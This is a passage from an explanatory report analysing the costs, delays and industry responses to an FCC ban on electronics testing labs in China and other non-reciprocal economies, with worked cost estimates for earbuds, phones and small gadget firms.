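|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | $850 | $1,275 | None |
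| Taiwan or Malaysia | $2,200 | $3,400 | $1,350 to $2,125 |
| United States | $3,800 | $5,850 | $2,950 to $4,575 |

Moving testing to the United States would more than quadruple the bill, but the current bill is small. For a company that sells 200,000 pairs of earbuds, even the highest extra cost in the table comes to about 2 cents a pair. That extra cost is also far below the $20,000 fee that the FCC suggested in April for devices tested in non-reciprocal economies. A fee of that size would immediately have made California a cheaper place to test a simple device.

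Part of the price gap may reflect differences in the work. The testing company Element argues in *FCC Bad Labs Ban* that a low quote often leaves out tests or operating modes, and that the customer pays again when a certification engineer notices the omission. Element competes with cheap labs, so it has an interest in this argument. But its advice to ask what a quote includes is sensible, particularly for a company comparing an unfamiliar lab in Taiwan with its usual one in Shenzhen.

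Delay could cost more than the tests. If the earbud company makes $5 on each pair, one week of lost sales costs it about $19,000, four times the highest extra cost in the table. Some customers would buy a week later, but a product that misses the Christmas season may not recover those sales.

Preliminary tests near the factory will therefore become more valuable. A repeat visit to the lab in Taiwan costs $1,200 in this example. If half of all samples fail, repeat visits add an average of $600 per product. That average falls to $120 if good preliminary testing in Shenzhen reduces failures to one in ten.

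### Phone makers and small gadget firms

Moving will be more complicated for large phone makers. Mashdigi's *The US-China tech war has spilled over to certification* predicts that companies such as Apple and Google will send prototypes from Chinese factories to labs in Taiwan, South Korea, the European Union or the United States. Each phone needs weeks of specialised tests, and a leaked prototype could spoil a launch.

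A phone maker can plan a launch a year ahead, reserve time in test chambers and send its own engineers with the prototypes. Even if moving the testing out of China added $200,000 to the cost for a model that sells ten million, that would be only 2 cents a phone. The company's main worry will be whether specialist equipment is available in the month it needs it.

A small firm might sell 20 kinds of wireless gadget, with 2,000 of each going to American customers. If every model fails once, testing in Taiwan instead of Shenzhen adds $42,500, or a little over $1 per gadget. Testing in the United States adds $91,500, or about $2.30 per gadget. Those increases matter for a gadget that sells for $15. The firm also has little power to get priority at a busy lab.

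CTB with Zhou Zhou also expected small and medium-sized firms with many models and short product cycles to suffer most. These firms could respond by selling fewer models in the United States, changing their designs less often or buying certified radio modules. Some American customers might notice a smaller choice of devices before higher prices.

### How testing companies are preparing

Multinational testing groups are best placed to move the work because they already have labs in several countries. In May, the French group Bureau Veritas told customers that the FCC's plan affected some of its labs, but that those in countries with reciprocal agreements could continue testing. Its *FCC Moves to Ban Testing Labs in Countries Without Reciprocal Agreements* (2026) wrongly described the April proposal as a final prohibition, so some customers may have started moving their testing early.

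Element advised manufacturers with products due for certification in late 2026 and 2027 to book capacity soon. Neither company's notice names a new building or gives the number of chambers the company plans to add. The notices are better evidence that the companies want to keep their customers than that enough capacity is coming.

According to Element, demand for testing is rising in South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Vietnam, Malaysia, Thailand, the United States and Europe. Thailand is risky because it is probably non-reciprocal, so a manufacturer that moves its testing there from China may have to move it again by December 2028.

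Taiwanese labs are near the factories and have long experience with consumer electronics, so they will probably gain a lot of work. Sporton, a Taiwanese testing company, already has a branch in the United States. The FCC's April document records suggestions that the government offer grants or tax breaks to small and medium-sized American labs. These would help labs pay for a chamber, but the FCC did not adopt the suggestions.

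Large Chinese labs can probably follow their customers to reciprocal economies, but CTB with Zhou Zhou warned that smaller labs with local customers might not have the money or contacts to do so. These smaller labs can still sell preliminary tests and tests for other markets.

Some factories are moving too. CE Pro noted that many manufacturers began looking for production sites outside China after the American tariffs of April 2025. A company that makes its speakers in Malaysia has less reason to test them in Shenzhen, so some testing might have left China even without the ban. But opening a factory takes time, and the engineers who design the product may stay in China.

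Compliance Testing, the American lab that China put on its countermeasure list in August, has campaigned for the ban. It says on its website that Chinese "Bad Labs" control a market worth $28 billion a year. That figure is hard to believe, because even at $4,000 per device it would mean seven million devices a year, or about 150 a day for each of the 126 labs in China. It must either include much more than FCC testing or be wrong. American labs could still gain business from the ban, but far less than $28 billion a year.

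### Warnings of delay and the FCC's answer

China's Commerce Ministry predicted that companies would face higher costs and need longer to deliver and improve their products, Xinhua reported. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, told Chi that the policy would create "direct and significant uncertainty" for American supply chains. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Ma that it could slow technological progress in the United States.

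Both Global Times articles support these warnings by quoting Element, so they add little independent evidence on lead times. He's prediction about technological progress is the least convincing of the three because the ban mainly affects ordinary products.

Many on the American side also expect higher costs. After the April proposal, the law firm Hogan Lovells wrote that a smaller pool of labs could raise costs and lengthen approval times (*FCC targets equipment testing and telecom licenses*). In 2025, American technology companies had asked the FCC not to ban labs just for being in China (Broadband Breakfast's *Don't Ban Test Labs in China, Tech Industry Says*). None of these sources estimates the size of the added costs or delays.

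The FCC acknowledged in April that its removal of untrustworthy labs had "reduced the supply of testing". It expected faster reviews for trusted labs to help expand capacity in the United States and partner countries. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) told the FCC in July that excluding labs in China and Hong Kong would also strengthen demand for American and allied labs.

Supporters and critics largely agree that when testing leaves China, labs elsewhere will be able to charge more, and that higher prices will give those labs a reason to add capacity. The two sides disagree about how long the shortage will last and whether the security benefits justify it. The FCC's position would be stronger if it had measured the spare capacity in partner countries before setting the deadline.

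Press reports of the October vote do not give an FCC estimate of the ban's cost, and the agency's published estimates are for other measures. The FCC thought its 2025 ownership rules were "highly unlikely" to seriously harm manufacturers or consumers, according to Communications Daily's *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal, FCC Says* (2025). That conclusion does not necessarily apply to the ban, which affects more than four-fifths of applications.

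Based on the figures in the table, the direct cost for every 10,000 simple products that pass first time would be roughly $13.5 million if the tests moved to Taiwan and $29.5 million if they moved to the United States. Phones would add much more per model, and so would delays. The direct cost is still probably small compared with American spending on electronics, and a long queue in 2029 would be a more serious problem than the higher fees.

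### Signs of progress

The most useful measure of progress would be the share of applications that rely on labs in China. A steady fall from 82 per cent at the end of 2026 to zero in December 2028 would put it at about 41 per cent at the end of 2027. It could be higher without the move having failed, because companies have good reason to use cheap labs for as long as they can. But if the share were still above 70 per cent in mid-2028, other labs would face a sudden rush.

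The FCC's public database lists the labs the agency recognises, so anyone can count new ones in Taiwan, Malaysia or Texas. But the count would not change if an existing lab added a large extension. Announcements of new test chambers and job advertisements for test engineers could reveal that kind of growth.

A manufacturer could check whether testing capacity was keeping up with demand by asking the same labs every few months for a quote and a starting date for a simple Bluetooth device. If a lab in Taiwan raised its price from $2,000 to $3,000 and its waiting time grew from one week to six, there would already be a shortage before the ban took effect.

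In April the FCC told its engineers to publish waiting times for Pre-Approval Guidance (PAG). These will be helpful for phones, but they measure only the wait at the FCC. A maker of ordinary earbuds could still face a long wait for a test chamber at the lab, even if PAG were running smoothly.

A new mutual recognition agreement (MRA) could at any time reduce the amount of testing that has to move. An MRA with India or Thailand would keep labs there in the programme, though they do too little of the testing to make much difference. An MRA with China would remove most of the need to move testing.

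The FCC could also grant waivers for particular products or postpone the date. It has postponed other deadlines for labs, most recently for their ownership reports. A postponement would be most likely if labs in China were still doing most of the testing in mid-2028 and large American companies were complaining about queues. It would hurt the labs that had built new chambers on time, so the FCC would do better to announce any change well before the deadline.
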